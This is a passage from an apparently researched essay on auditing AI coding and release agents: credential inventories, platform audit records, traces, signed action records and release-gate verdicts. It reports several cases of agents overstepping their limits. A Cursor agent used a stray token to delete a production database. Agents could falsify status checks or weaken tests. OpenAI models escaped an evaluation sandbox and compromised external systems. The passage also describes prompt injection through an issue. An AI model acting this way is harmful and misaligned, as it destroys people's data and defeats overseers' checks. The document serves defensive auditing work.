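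Finding this wider reach requires a scan of the stored data, because declared scopes don't include secrets that ended up in transcripts by accident. With the scan results, the inventory could have shown a path from an outside company's read-only key to Cursor's business tools while there was still time to clean the records or withdraw the key. Cursor has since added secret scanning to its code repositories and extended it to other internal data.

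The inventory could also have helped Cursor decide which credentials to replace first. Cursor's account lists the first revocations before the malicious extension was published, but doesn't date them. If that order is right, the credential for the cache was still valid after the company had started replacing others. A list of every credential that can change what users download would have been a good place to start.

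The extension could have extended the chain to the people who installed it. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it gathered information about the machine and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection through which an attacker can get back in. Cursor warned users that uninstalling the extension might not be enough. If the release team's developer had installed it, the team would have had to treat every secret that the developer's account could read as stolen, including the search server's key and the Git credentials. The team would also have needed a list of those secrets that wasn't on that laptop.

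## What delivery platforms and logs record

The agent sessions that leaked credentials at Cursor also recorded what those agents had done. An auditor needs such records as well as an inventory, which covers only what an agent could use.

Suppose the log for version 2.4 of the library records that the release agent read some issues and made one request to publish. This is evidence that the agent asked to publish the library, but not that the library was the only package it could publish. Even years of logs would never reveal the registry token's wider scope if the agent never tried to publish another package.

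The inventory, by contrast, can only show that an agent did not use something. For example, if the agent had no key and no network route to the search server, it can't have used that server. This reasoning requires a complete inventory. One logged call to an unlisted tool proves that the inventory is incomplete, but the absence of such calls is weak evidence that it is complete if the log doesn't record every call.

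Even a full log of calls does not always show an action's outcome. Koch separates being eligible to execute an action from executing it, observing the outcome and finding the outcome acceptable. If a registry accepts a new package version but its reply never reaches the agent, the agent's log will contain a request and a timeout, although the version is already public.

### Justifiability

Azarang calls a release justifiable if the evidence available at the time licensed it. The test is a check over existing records that refuses the release when a required relationship is missing. Provenance and traceability have no equivalent, since neither can return "no". The definition applies to a promotion, which is the move of an AI system from one environment to another, for instance from testing to production. It has four conditions:

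- Artifact continuity: the team deploys the exact artifact that it evaluated.
- Behavioural continuity: the agent configuration that runs is the one the team evaluated, along with its source code and environment.
- Evidence continuity: the test results come from that configuration and not from an earlier one.
- Authority continuity: an entitled person approved this particular thing, within the right scope and in the right order relative to the evidence.

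The release team's library isn't an AI system, but the release agent is, and the team promotes it whenever it changes the agent's workflow.

Checking behavioural continuity requires a rule about which differences are allowed, because production and test environments are supposed to differ and a comparison of their complete records would always find a difference. Azarang's check, for example, blocks a promotion if the source code, the instructions or the model has changed, but only reports a different environment label.

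The authority continuity check compares only the time and scope of an approval with the evidence. It can catch an approval that came before the tests, but it can't show whether the approver read the results.

### What 47 platforms record by default

Such a check can only use records that exist, so Azarang surveyed the documentation of 20 CI/CD platforms, such as GitHub Actions and Jenkins, and 27 platforms that serve models or run agents, such as Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic's Claude platform. For each platform, Azarang looked for four records: a digest of the artifact, an approval with a name and a time, provenance, and a digest of the whole agent configuration. Each of the resulting 188 cells has one of three labels.

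- *Default* means that the platform creates the record whenever somebody uses the feature concerned. GitHub Actions computes a digest for every upload made with the current versions of its upload step, so its artifact digest is default.
- *Opt-in* means that somebody has to add or switch on something else first. Provenance on GitHub Actions is opt-in because the team must add an attestation step to the workflow.
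- *Absent* means that the pages consulted describe no such record. Anyone can refute this label by pointing to a page that does.

| Record | CI/CD platforms: default / opt-in / absent | Agent and model platforms: default / opt-in / absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digest of the artifact | 5 / 4 / 11 | 7 / 2 / 18 |
| Approval with name and time | 13 / 2 / 5 | 8 / 5 / 14 |
| Provenance | 0 / 6 / 14 | 11 / 3 / 13 |
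| Digest of the agent configuration | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 2 / 25 |
| Numbered version of the agent configuration (graded separately) | Not counted | 16 / 2 / 9 |

No platform records a digest of the whole agent configuration by default. This is expected of CI/CD platforms, which move artifacts and have no concept of an agent configuration. The agent platforms do have this concept, and 16 of the 27 give the configuration a numbered or named version that nobody is supposed to change.

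Google's Cloud Build records the approver's account, the time, the decision and a comment for every build that requires approval. Most agent platforms, by contrast, either have no approval step beyond deployment itself or have an approval record that depends on an administrative feature. The most complete deployment record among the agent platforms is off by default, and records for the period before an administrator turns it on cannot be recovered. Several platforms record who requested a deployment but not who approved it. One overwrites its "last modified by" field on every edit, so the name there may belong to somebody who corrected a description months later.

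The 11 default provenance records on agent platforms also have weaknesses. Amazon SageMaker, Google Vertex AI and Azure ML link a model to its origins by storage address rather than by digest. NVIDIA's catalogue is the exception. It provides signed models and an inventory for each digest, but only for what NVIDIA itself publishes.

The survey is a single-author preprint. Azarang discloses that language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, graded each cell in two separate sessions, the second without access to the first one's grades. The sessions agreed on 150 of the 188 cells, or 80 percent, and Azarang settled the rest. This agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two people would be, because two sessions of one model may well misread a page in the same way.

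The two grading sessions agreed on the configuration digest for 43 of 47 records. In all four disagreements, the first session had graded the record as default and the blind one as opt-in or absent. The zero in the table therefore depends on a strict reading of "whole". Ollama, a program for running models, computes a digest over the model's weights, prompt template, system prompt and parameters, but not over the serving configuration. An auditor could use that digest to check whether somebody had edited the system prompt, but not to detect a changed tool.

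Documentation can also differ from what a platform does. If vendors overstate what their platforms record, the "default" counts are too high, but the "absent" counts are less affected. Azarang hashed each page when it was graded and plans to repeat the survey by February 2027, so the hashes should help distinguish a changed page from a disagreement about its meaning.

### When version 7 is no longer the same version 7

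What a numbered version covers depends on the platform. Vertex AI always creates revisions of an agent and documents them as immutable. But the fields in a revision contain storage addresses, so the revision fixes a file's location but not its contents. Some other fields are not part of the revision, and changing one of them changes every revision at once.

Each deployment on Vercel, a hosting platform, is also immutable. But a team can change which model answers without deploying anything, by setting routing rules in its gateway, the service that passes requests on to models. If an auditor compared the deployment tested in March with the one running in May, the identifiers would match even though the behaviour may have changed. Behaviour can also change while a tool's version stays fixed, but here a setting in the customer's own account is enough to cause it.

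These version numbers are still useful. Anthropic's managed agents, for example, have a single version number covering the model, instructions, tools and skills, so a record of "version 7" at least shows which deliberate edit the team had reached. An outsider can't use the number to check the content. Azarang cites a separate study of nine model providers and seven hosting services, none of which published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the documented one.

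OpenAI has been moving away from keeping versions for its customers. Its deprecation schedule set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for reusable prompts, which customers could store and call by identifier and version number, as well as for Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents, and the hosted evaluation tools. According to OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder*, Agent Builder did shut down that day. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) describes the end of the evaluation tools as scheduled for 1 December, and OpenAI's migration guide for prompts also describes the prompts' shutdown as scheduled. The prompts were probably retired along with Agent Builder, but this is unconfirmed.

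The guide tells customers to move the text of their prompts into their application code. That could improve the record for future releases, because a Git commit identifies the exact text by digest, while a request to OpenAI contained only an identifier and version number, such as prompt `pmpt_123`, version 1. For older releases, if a log from the summer contains that identifier and the customer kept no copy of the text, the auditor may find that the text no longer exists.

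### Declared and realized assurance in 30 repositories

The survey measured what platforms can record, and in a companion study Azarang used a scale of assurance depth to examine what 30 public GitHub repositories actually record about their releases.

| Depth | What has to happen before a release |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | An authorized person approves, with no evidence required |
| 2 | An automated check passes, but its result isn't tied to an artifact's identity |
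| 3 | A check passes and its result is tied to a digest |
| 4 | The same as 3, and the approval refers to that digest |

The numbers are only ranks. Depth 2 isn't necessarily safer than depth 1, since tests and a person's approval protect against different mistakes, and a pipeline with both but no digest gets a 2.

Each repository has an intended depth, based on its workflow files and settings, and a realized depth, based on what it published. The release team's pipeline would have an intended depth of 2, because the publishing script runs the tests but doesn't link the result to anything. Adding an attestation step would raise the intended depth to 3. The realized depth would reach 3 only if an auditor could find an attestation for the released file.

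Azarang selected 15 of the repositories because their documentation said that they used attestations or SLSA tooling, so all 15 had an intended depth of 3. Five realized that depth in full. Each of their released files had a digest that led to an attestation, and anyone could check this without an account. Two fell short because they published files with digests but no discoverable attestations. The other eight were undetermined.

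The undetermined group is large partly because Azarang added a rule after grading. An outside check had found that 17 of the 30 repositories, including seven of the 15 attestation users, published only source code on GitHub. Their built packages go to a registry that the study didn't examine. Under the new rule, a release with no uploaded files can't count as a failure to tie evidence to a digest, so nine grades changed to undetermined. Without the rule, nine of the 15 attestation users, rather than two, would have counted as falling short.

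I'd normally be suspicious of a rule with that much effect on the result.

This one is sound, though, because an empty release page is not evidence about a package in a registry. Azarang also kept the earlier grades and dated the correction.

The two grading passes matched on 23 of 30 intended depths and 19 of 30 realized depths. This is poor agreement for a five-point scale, but both passes identified the same five full realizations before reconciliation. They differed on how far the others fell short.

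Five of 15 and five of seven are both fair summaries, but they give very different impressions. With only seven measurable repositories, the true share for similar projects could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 96 percent, and even that range understates the uncertainty because the seven aren't a random sample. The repositories' branch protection settings were unavailable to the study because only administrators can see them, so some realized depths may be too low. None of the measured pipelines delivers an agent configuration, so the study doesn't estimate how often a declared check on an agent's behaviour is realized.

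### Traces of tool calls

None of these delivery records shows which tools an agent called during a run. For that, many teams use traces. A trace is a tree of timed operations, called spans, and OpenTelemetry is the common open standard for them. Its conventions for generative AI include a span for each tool call. When the release agent opens a pull request, the span might contain:

```json
{
  "name": "execute_tool create_pull_request",
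  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "create_pull_request",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_81"
  }
}
```

Other attributes can identify the agent, the model and a source of retrieved data. Recording the tool's arguments and results is optional because they may contain private information. Without them, an auditor knows that the agent opened a pull request but not in which repository. The conventions were still under development in late 2025 and had no attribute for the credential used for a call or the person who approved it. A team can add its own attributes for these, but another team's auditor won't know where to find them.

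The harness normally writes the span and sends it to a collector. Someone who controls the harness can leave a call out or invent one, and whoever runs the collector or the database behind it can delete spans later. OpenTelemetry doesn't sign spans. Many teams also keep only a sample of their traces to save money, so a call may be missing because its trace wasn't kept.

Koch treats traces as candidate evidence. A span marked successful doesn't prove that the caller had authority to act, or that the final effect matched what a reviewer saw. Koch therefore gives each source of evidence a list of the properties it may establish, written by someone other than the source's producer. A unit test can't establish that a human approved something, even if its output contains a field recording approval.

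### Session files, commit links and Agent Trace

Coding agents also keep their own session files, usually with more detail than a trace. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) maps where Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity command-line agent store these files, which in all four cases is in folders in the user's profile. A session can include the request, the commands, their output and the names of internal systems. But the developer can normally edit or delete these files, as can any program running under the same account, including the agent if it has a shell.

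Some platforms keep a copy of agent records out of the developer's reach. According to Koch, GitLab records agent sessions and audit events, including those from outside agents connected through its MCP server, and Devin keeps a timeline of events for each session. An administrator or the vendor may still be able to change these records. In *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, Emirdag (2026) raises this problem for every log that an agent's operator controls and proposes that an independent party hold the evidence.

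An audit of version 2.4 can use a session only if something links that session to the code in that version. An agent can add a line to the commit message that names the agent as co-author or gives the web address of its session. Git computes a commit's identifier from the message as well as the files, so nobody can change that line later without changing the identifier. However, whoever creates the commit can remove the line beforehand or write anything there, including another session's address. The linked session may also disappear, and a session run on a laptop may have no web address.

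Agent Trace, a proposal that Cursor published in January 2026, works at a finer level, connecting ranges of lines in a revision to a conversation and a model. Gao and colleagues include it among proposals to record what agents did and which files or lines were affected. The `tool` field in its records holds the name and version of the program that produced the trace, such as the code editor, not the tools that the agent called.

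Agent Trace would help the release team identify which lines of a merged change came from the agent on the laptop. If the conversation survived, it might show that the agent chose a library after a web search. The trace alone would contain nothing about the search server or its key. Any person or program that can write to the trace file can also attribute the lines to someone else.

### Signed records of single actions

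Several proposals at the IETF, which develops internet standards, would create a separate signed record for each action. They build on SCITT, an architecture for registering signed statements about supply chains in a log that only allows additions. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) argues that neither MCP nor the agent runtimes specify a standard, tamper-evident record of an agent's actions.

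Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, describes the most detailed of these records. A Capsule is a JSON file about one action, and its creation works roughly as follows:

1. The producer, for example the program that controls the agent's tool calls, records the verdict: executed, blocked, denied, errored or timed out. A refused action gets a Capsule too, because a log of successes alone can't show that a control ever worked.
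2. It records the effect, and distinguishes an attempt that it sent from a result that it observed. Inputs, outputs and responses appear only as digests, which keeps private data out of the file.
3. It records who settled the decision and whether a human was involved.
4. It computes a digest that serves as the Capsule's ID, and can sign that ID with a private key.
5. A registrar can then put the ID into a public or shared log and obtain a receipt.

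If the registry's reply to the publish request came late, the producer would record the result in another Capsule and leave the original unchanged. The auditor could see that the agent's first record described only an attempt.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with a particular key signed the ID. Mih leaves the verifier to decide whether the key's owner had any right to speak for the release team. The team would have to publish a list of its keys somewhere that the agent can't edit.

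The Capsule also doesn't define the authority behind an action. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) adds a reference to proof that someone authorized the particular action, and another to the stored information on which the agent acted. A verifier could then detect when an agent took a permitted action, and executed it correctly, because of text from an untrusted source. The malicious issue, where every credential was valid, is such a case. However, the proposal refers to an early revision of the Capsule format. Mih's current revision, the sixth, accepts only its own format, so the two may need some work to be compatible.

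Rampalli notes that a reference isn't proof, and that being able to detect tampering with a record doesn't show the record was honest to begin with. A compromised harness can sign a false Capsule as easily as a true one, or create none at all. Registration helps guard against later changes. Because the log holds the ID and not the file, a producer could still discard an embarrassing Capsule, but an auditor would find an ID with no matching file and could ask why.

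All of these are Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless someone renews them, and none is a standard. The table compares them with the records teams can use today.

| Record | Tool | Data | Credential | Approver | Who could alter it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenTelemetry span | Name and call ID | Source ID; arguments and results if switched on | No standard field | No standard field | Whoever controls the harness, collector or database |
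| Link from a commit to a session | Only in the session | Only in the session | At most in the session | At most in the session | The commit's author beforehand; the session's owner or host afterwards |
| Agent Trace | Program that produced the trace, not the tools called | Files, lines and conversation | None | None | Anyone who can write the trace |
| Agent Action Capsule | Type of effect | Digests of inputs and outputs | Reference to an authority | Who settled the decision; whether a human took part | The producer before signing; later changes are detectable |

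### One publish action

Suppose a maintainer starts the release workflow for version 2.4. The agent reads the issues and requests `publish`. A separate job runs the tests and uploads the package with the registry token, which a second maintainer created last year. The team keeps only the default records and the agent's session log.

| Step | Record | What it identifies | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
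| A maintainer starts the run | GitHub's run history | Account, time, commit and workflow | Approval of the finished package |
| The agent requests `publish` | Session log | Tools called, in order | Digest of the agent configuration; the pull-request server's own credential |
| The job tests and uploads | Job log | Run, script and name of the secret | Digest of the package, unless the script prints it |
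| The registry accepts the package | Registry's records | Package, digest, time and the second maintainer's account | The run, the agent and the maintainer who started it |

GitHub stores the agent's request and the publishing job under one run, so the link between them is good, but it may not last. GitHub deletes logs after 90 days by default, and people with write access can delete them sooner.

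The chain first breaks at the approval. The maintainer authorized the run before the package existed and before the tests had run, and that order of events is enough to fail Azarang's authority condition. GitHub can pause the publishing job until somebody approves it, and will then record the approver, the decision and any comment. That wouldn't help much here, because the tests run inside the same job, so the approver would still decide before seeing the results. The team should move the tests and the build into an earlier job, and show the approver the package's digest.

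The break at the registry is worse. The registry records the package's digest but not the run that produced it, and GitHub's record of the run may not include that digest. Uploading the package to GitHub as well would only partly help, because GitHub's default digest covers the archive that contains the upload. The auditor would have to download the archive before it expires, extract the package and hash it again. An attestation step would link the package's digest directly to the workflow and commit. A short-lived token would also identify the run to the registry, in place of the second maintainer's account.

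A Capsule could cover the same gap if the publishing job recorded a digest of the registry's reply. Because the job would be producing evidence about its own publishing step, the auditor should still compare that evidence with the registry's record.

Even with both breaks repaired, the agent would still be poorly identified. The workflow file pins the instructions to a commit but doesn't name the model, and nothing in GitHub's records establishes which program was behind the pull-request server. From the records that platforms keep by default, the most the team could learn is the model's name, which a session log may contain.

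Further back, the commit may include the library that the agent on the developer's laptop found through the search server. If that agent added a session link, the auditor can ask for the session. Otherwise, the only record of the search is a file in the developer's home directory, which the developer may have deleted to free space.

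## What missing or unverified access does to an assurance claim

Suppose the developer did delete the session file. Version 2.4 of the library is on the registry, and the team says that the agent used only approved tools to prepare it. The auditor knows that the agent on the laptop could call a search server that nobody had approved, but can't find out whether it did. There is a short argument about what this does to the team's claim:

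1. An assurance claim concerns a particular agent configuration.
2. Bindings are part of that configuration.
3. Evidence supports the claim only if someone can tie it to that configuration.
4. A missing or unverified binding breaks the tie.

The claim is undetermined, meaning the evidence can neither support nor refute it. The claim may still be true, since the agent may never have called the search server.

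The argument works well for this claim but less well for some others about the same release, and every premise needs some qualification.

### Undetermined claims and failed claims

"Inconclusive", a verdict already used in formal evaluations, fits missing or unverified access. In the Common Criteria (2022) methodology for evaluating the security of IT products, every verdict starts as inconclusive and stays that way until the evaluator assigns a pass or a fail. The overall verdict is a pass only if every part passes. But obviously inconsistent evidence counts as a fail. If the inventory says the tracker token is read-only but the tracker's settings allow it to write, the auditor has found an error rather than missing evidence.

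Financial auditors make a similar distinction. The international standard in IRBA's *ISA 705 Revised* separates accounts that are materially misstated from accounts that may be, where the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to tell. Under the US rules in PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an auditor without enough evidence may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and should explain why in the report.

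ND-iTC, a group that writes evaluation rules for network devices, is stricter. If the evaluator can't complete a required activity, the product fails. Rare exceptions are allowed only if the certification body agrees and the report documents them.

The stricter rule makes sense because a release gate that let undetermined claims through would reward teams for keeping fewer records. If the deleted session contained a call to the search server, the developer changed the claim from false to undetermined by deleting it. The verdict should still be "undetermined", because the evidence doesn't settle the claim, but the team can separately decide to block releases for undetermined claims as well as false ones.

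### Checking the code instead of the agent

Claims about the finished code are the clearest exception to the premise that a claim is about an agent configuration. If the published package passes its tests, it does so regardless of who wrote it or which tools they used. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) builds on this by calling evidence "hard" if accepting it requires no trust in the agent, as with a repeated test run or a commit hash. It calls the agent's account of its reasoning "soft".

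Proofs can establish more than tests can. In proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, the author of a program supplies a proof that the program has some property, and a small checker verifies the proof. Users have to trust the checker but not the author. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) takes a similar approach to an agent's answers to questions about software. Ordinary code in the harness determines which evidence counts, and the result is a certificate that a third party can recheck without running the model again.

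This objection is largely right. If someone has proved that the library never reads past the end of a buffer, an inventory of the release agent's tools adds almost nothing to the proof.

An agent's access can undermine weaker checks on its work. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check in it. An agent with that permission could mark a failed test as passed or weaken the test itself. The auditor therefore needs either to know whether the agent could change the tests or their results, or to rerun the tests from a copy that the agent couldn't change. A review by a second model is less of a safeguard, because the two models may make the same mistakes. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) warns that using different model families removes some shared causes of failure but doesn't establish that the models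 fail independently.

Checking the code does not show what data the agent read, which credentials it used or what it changed elsewhere. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes good code but exposes secrets while writing it.

A case from April 2026 shows how much damage an agent can do outside the code. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), a Cursor agent was doing a routine task in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an API token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's infrastructure provider. The volume held the production database, and the same call deleted its backups. Every test in the repository could have passed both before and after the deletion. The resulting crisis lasted 30 hours.

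### A source digest doesn't cover a token's scope

Whether bindings belong to the agent configuration depends partly on the definition. Azarang's definition lists the source code, model version, instructions, retrieval configuration, tool definitions, runtime configuration and environment. This list covers tools and data sources but not credentials.

The PocketOS database deletion shows why the definition of an agent should include its credentials. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* describes the token the agent used as broadly scoped. With a narrower token, the same model with the same instructions and tools could have made the same call, and the provider would have refused it. A definition that omits credentials may be enough to predict what an agent will attempt, but not the result.

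This also limits Azarang's exception for teams that fix the model, instructions and tools in the repository. A source digest may be enough for a claim about how such an agent behaves, but a claim about what it *could* do also needs the token's scope. A maintainer can widen the token's permissions at the registry without making a commit, so the agent could become able to publish every package in the account while the source digest stayed the same.

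### When old evidence still counts

Some platforms already require evidence to match the configuration. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that a required check must pass on the latest commit, so results from earlier commits don't count. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a release in which a review led to a new commit after the tests had run, and the system discarded the test evidence and the approval. This single episode doesn't show how reliably the system catches outdated evidence.

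*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) takes the strictest position and allows no evidence to transfer from one deployment to another. Taken literally, this would mean repeating every test of the release agent after correcting a typo in its instructions.

Product certification is more flexible. FMV, the Swedish defence agency whose scheme certifies IT products, offers "assurance continuity" for products it has already certified, which includes re-evaluating them and maintaining their existing certificates. Koch proposes a more precise rule for engineering with agents. Each piece of evidence lists what it depends on, such as a model, tool or policy, and a change to any of these invalidates it. For example, a new model invalidates a review that the old model wrote, but not a signed build attestation. The team may reuse evidence only if its list of dependencies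 is complete and nothing on it has changed.

For the release agent, a change to the remote pull-request server would invalidate any earlier check that the server opens pull requests in only one repository, but it wouldn't affect test results for the library.

### Sandboxes and irrelevant bindings

A missing binding doesn't always matter to the claim. For example, an unlisted tool that converts units on the local machine doesn't affect whether the agent could publish other packages. But an auditor can dismiss a binding as irrelevant only after finding it, and an undiscovered binding could give the agent any kind of access unless something restricts which bindings are possible.

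A sandbox can provide that limit. If the automated job runs in a container that can connect only to the issue tracker, the pull-request server and the package registry, the agent can't have used an unlisted server at any other address. The auditor can therefore rule out missing bindings to such servers without identifying any of them. This often takes less work than a full inventory, and it also covers tools that didn't exist when the team set up the container.

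The sandbox's settings are also a declaration that someone has to verify, for example by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside. Permitted services can also do more than the team intended. Kainan and Hershman recall the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, which were supposed to be isolated from the internet, got out of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages they weren't supposed to share through an internal server for storing software packages. The release agent's container would have to allow access to the pull-request server, so the agent could put a secret in the text of a pull request.

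A sandbox around the automated job also does nothing about the laptop.

### What each claim needs

How much a missing binding matters therefore depends on the claim. The table lists four common claims and the facts about an agent's access that each one requires. These facts include the parts of a binding and the record of what the agent did.

| Fact | The code is correct | The process followed policy | No confidential data left | An incident could be reconstructed |
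| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Not needed | If the policy limits models or harnesses | Every agent that could read the data | The configuration that ran |
| Resources | Those that could alter the tests, their results or the package | All of them | All that hold confidential data or can send data out | Those that the agent used |
| Credentials and scope | Write access to the same things | If the policy limits them | Everything the credentials can read or write | The credential behind each call and its owner |
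| Version | Package and tests | Every tool that needed a review | Every tool that handles the data | The version in use at the time |
| Conditions | Not needed | All, including approvals | Enforced limits on the network | Who or what started the run |
| Record of use | Not needed if the auditor repeats the tests | Calls and approvals | Content that went out, unless a block made sending impossible | Calls with arguments and results |

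The confidentiality claim is the hardest to support because it covers every channel through which data could leave. A single unknown channel leaves the claim undetermined, and a search for undeclared bindings can only put an upper limit on how many it missed.

A team with good records can support the reconstruction claim even if its agent has far too much access. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that the infrastructure write a record before it carries out each action, and not carry out the action if the write fails. Each record includes the party the agent is acting for, the scope and the policy version. The records are complete only for actions that pass through this infrastructure.

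Credentials are again easy to overlook. Kainan and Hershman's format requires each record to name an accountable owner and the harness, and links the commit to the sessions that affected it, but it has no dedicated field for the credential used for a call. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* also omits credentials from its minimum record, which includes the model or agent, tool calls, dependency changes and manual edits. An investigator at PocketOS would have had to find the token in the text of the session.

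### TAIP and evidence for the active configuration

To turn these requirements into a release decision, a program has to compare the available evidence with the current configuration. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, built such a program, the Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP) Assurance Engine. They applied it to RepoAudit, an agent that searches repositories for bugs and whose findings can block a merge. TAIP checks whether a team can still rely on RepoAudit.

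The claim is the root of a tree. Below it are objectives and risks, and at the bottom are individual tests. The result for the root is

$$R = \mathrm{ASSURE}(T, \pi, B(E, \kappa))$$

where T is the tree, π the team's policy, E all the stored evidence and κ a fingerprint of the active configuration. The function B admits only evidence whose scope, configuration, origin, age and integrity match. If the model changes, κ changes and the old evidence no longer gets in. If only the policy changes, TAIP judges the same evidence by the new rules.

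Each test gets the average score of its admitted evidence, and each higher node gets a weighted average of the nodes below it. The verdict doesn't depend on the score alone.

| Verdict | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Inconclusive | Required evidence is missing or doesn't match |
| Fail | A mandatory test fails, or the score is below the threshold |
| Pass with exceptions | The total passes, but an optional part has a problem |
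| Pass | None of the above |

Suppose a claim rests on two tests with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.75. If the first test scores 1 and the second scores 0, the weighted total is 0.8, which is above the threshold. The verdict is "fail" if the second test is mandatory and "pass with exceptions" if it is optional. If the second test is required and has no matching evidence, the verdict is "inconclusive", whatever the first test scores.

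As written, the formula applies weights only to the parts with admitted evidence, so an optional test with no evidence would drop out and the total would be 1 instead of 0.8. A team that uses this design should mark every binding fact it needs as required, or missing evidence will score better than bad evidence.

Lupo and colleagues collected 80 RepoAudit runs, 40 with each of two OpenAI models. The verdict went from "pass with exceptions" to "fail" when they applied a stricter policy to the same evidence, and became "inconclusive" when they changed the model. They then measured how quickly TAIP published a new verdict, against a 5-second limit.

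| Test | Longest time |
| --- | --- |
| One configuration, three policy changes | 1.1 ms |
| 1,000 configurations, one worker process, 30 repetitions | 1.62 s |
| 1,000 configurations, eight worker processes, 30 repetitions | 0.317 s |

These times are short because TAIP only computes averages over evidence it already has. They exclude running RepoAudit, waiting for the model provider and collecting the results. After a change of model, a team has to repeat all of that before it can get a result other than "inconclusive", and the paper doesn't measure how long that takes. The 1,000 configurations were also copies of one set of evidence with different fingerprints, all on one machine. The paper leaves to future work whether TAIP admits the right evidence, especially when somebody is trying to mislead it.

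TAIP can react only to observable changes. Lupo and colleagues point out that a provider can replace a model without changing its name. Their list of configuration details includes the model, provider route, repository, prompt and evidence window, but not credentials or tool servers. To use TAIP for the release agent, the team would have to add each token's scope and a digest of each server's tool list.

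### Readiness contracts

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) is about agents that employees without engineering training build for themselves. Its motivating case is the legal department of a large aerospace company, where nobody could say how anyone would notice if such an agent stopped working correctly.

Their answer is a readiness contract, a list of observable conditions that an agent must meet before people rely on it. For an agent that extracts data from technical documents, the contract requires that:

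- the agent can reach its source documents;
- test queries return current material;
- the tools return the expected fields;
- the output has the right structure;
- the agent has a valid owner and someone to escalate problems to.

A prototype auditor, a customized version of ChatGPT, checks an agent against its contract. It has to separate confirmed findings from reproducible risks, unknowns and checks that don't apply. Levy and Berger wrote down the expected finding for each of six scenarios before testing the auditor on them.

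| Scenario | Status of the evidence | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A required document is unavailable | Confirmed | Not ready |
| A required output field is missing | Confirmed | Not ready |
| The transcript shows a tool error | Confirmed | Not ready |
| The agent has no valid owner | Confirmed | Not ready |
| Nobody can verify how recent the sources are | Unknown | Readiness unknown |
| The agent's private configuration can't be inspected | Not externally verifiable | Don't claim verification |

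The auditor's decisions were consistent with the expected finding in all six scenarios. The scenario without an owner shows the difference between a missing thing and missing evidence. The agent fails because the contract requires an owner and there isn't one. The sources, by contrast, do have an age, but the auditor can't see it.

The six scenarios, which the researchers wrote themselves, demonstrate the auditor but don't measure how well it performs. None of them describes an agent that was ready, so an auditor that never approved anything could have done equally well. Levy and Berger acknowledge that the auditor is exposed to the same silent changes in models and tools as the agents it checks.

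### How GitHub can turn "inconclusive" into "success"

A careful verdict is useless if the delivery platform misreads it. Suppose the release team adds this job to its workflow and makes it a required check before merging:

```yaml
check-bindings:
  needs: collect
  if: needs.collect.outputs.inventory == 'found'
  runs-on: ubuntu-latest
  steps:
    - run: ./scripts/check-bindings.sh
```

If the earlier job finds no inventory, GitHub skips this one and reports it as "Success", which lets the merge go ahead even if the check is required. The team's gate would therefore block a bad inventory but not a missing one. A "neutral" result also satisfies a required check.

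Kainan and Hershman therefore want the evidence check to fail outright when evidence is missing, a signature is invalid or a session log doesn't match its digest. The release team can do this by deleting the `if` line and having the script exit with an error when there is no inventory. The script should also exit with an error when the result is "inconclusive", unless someone has recorded an exception.

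### Four verdicts on version 2.4

In this example, the team's policy allows the agent to use only approved tools and requires a person to approve the tested package before publication. The issue tracker also contains confidential, unpublished security reports.

To check the claim that the code is correct, the auditor first confirms that a person reviewed every change to the tests, then downloads the package from the registry and runs the tests in a clean environment. The tests pass, which supports the claim for the behaviour they cover, even without any information about the search server. The result doesn't show that the library the agent may have found through a web search is harmless.

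The team broke the approval rule because the only approval came before the tests. The auditor can't determine whether the team followed the rule about approved tools because the session was deleted. Under the Common Criteria rule, a claim fails if any part of it fails, so the policy claim fails.

The confidentiality claim is undetermined. In the automated job, the agent could read the security reports and send text to the remote pull-request server, and the session log may not include what it sent. On the laptop, the agent could have put part of a report into a search query. The search company may still have the queries made with the developer's key, and this claim doesn't depend on who made them.

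The auditor tests the reconstruction claim by picking a pull request and trying to trace it. The team has no record of the credential that the remote server used at the code host, and the session from the agent's work on the laptop is gone. If neither the server's operator nor the agent's vendor can supply the missing records, the claim is false.

The last verdict is an exception to the argument at the start of this section. A claim that records are good enough is about the records themselves, so a gap in them is evidence against the claim.

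| Claim | Verdict | What would improve it for version 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code is correct | Pass, as far as the tests go | Tests or a review of the new library |
| The process followed policy | Fail | Approval after the tests; a session log kept off the laptop |
| No confidential data left | Undetermined | A tracker token that can't read security reports; a log of outgoing text |
| An incident could be reconstructed | Fail | Copies of the session logs; a record of the server's credential |

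The team could also make a narrower claim. "The automated job contacted only the permitted domains" is much easier to support than "no confidential data left", and it may be all that users of an open-source library want to know.

### The cost of blocking and the risk of exceptions

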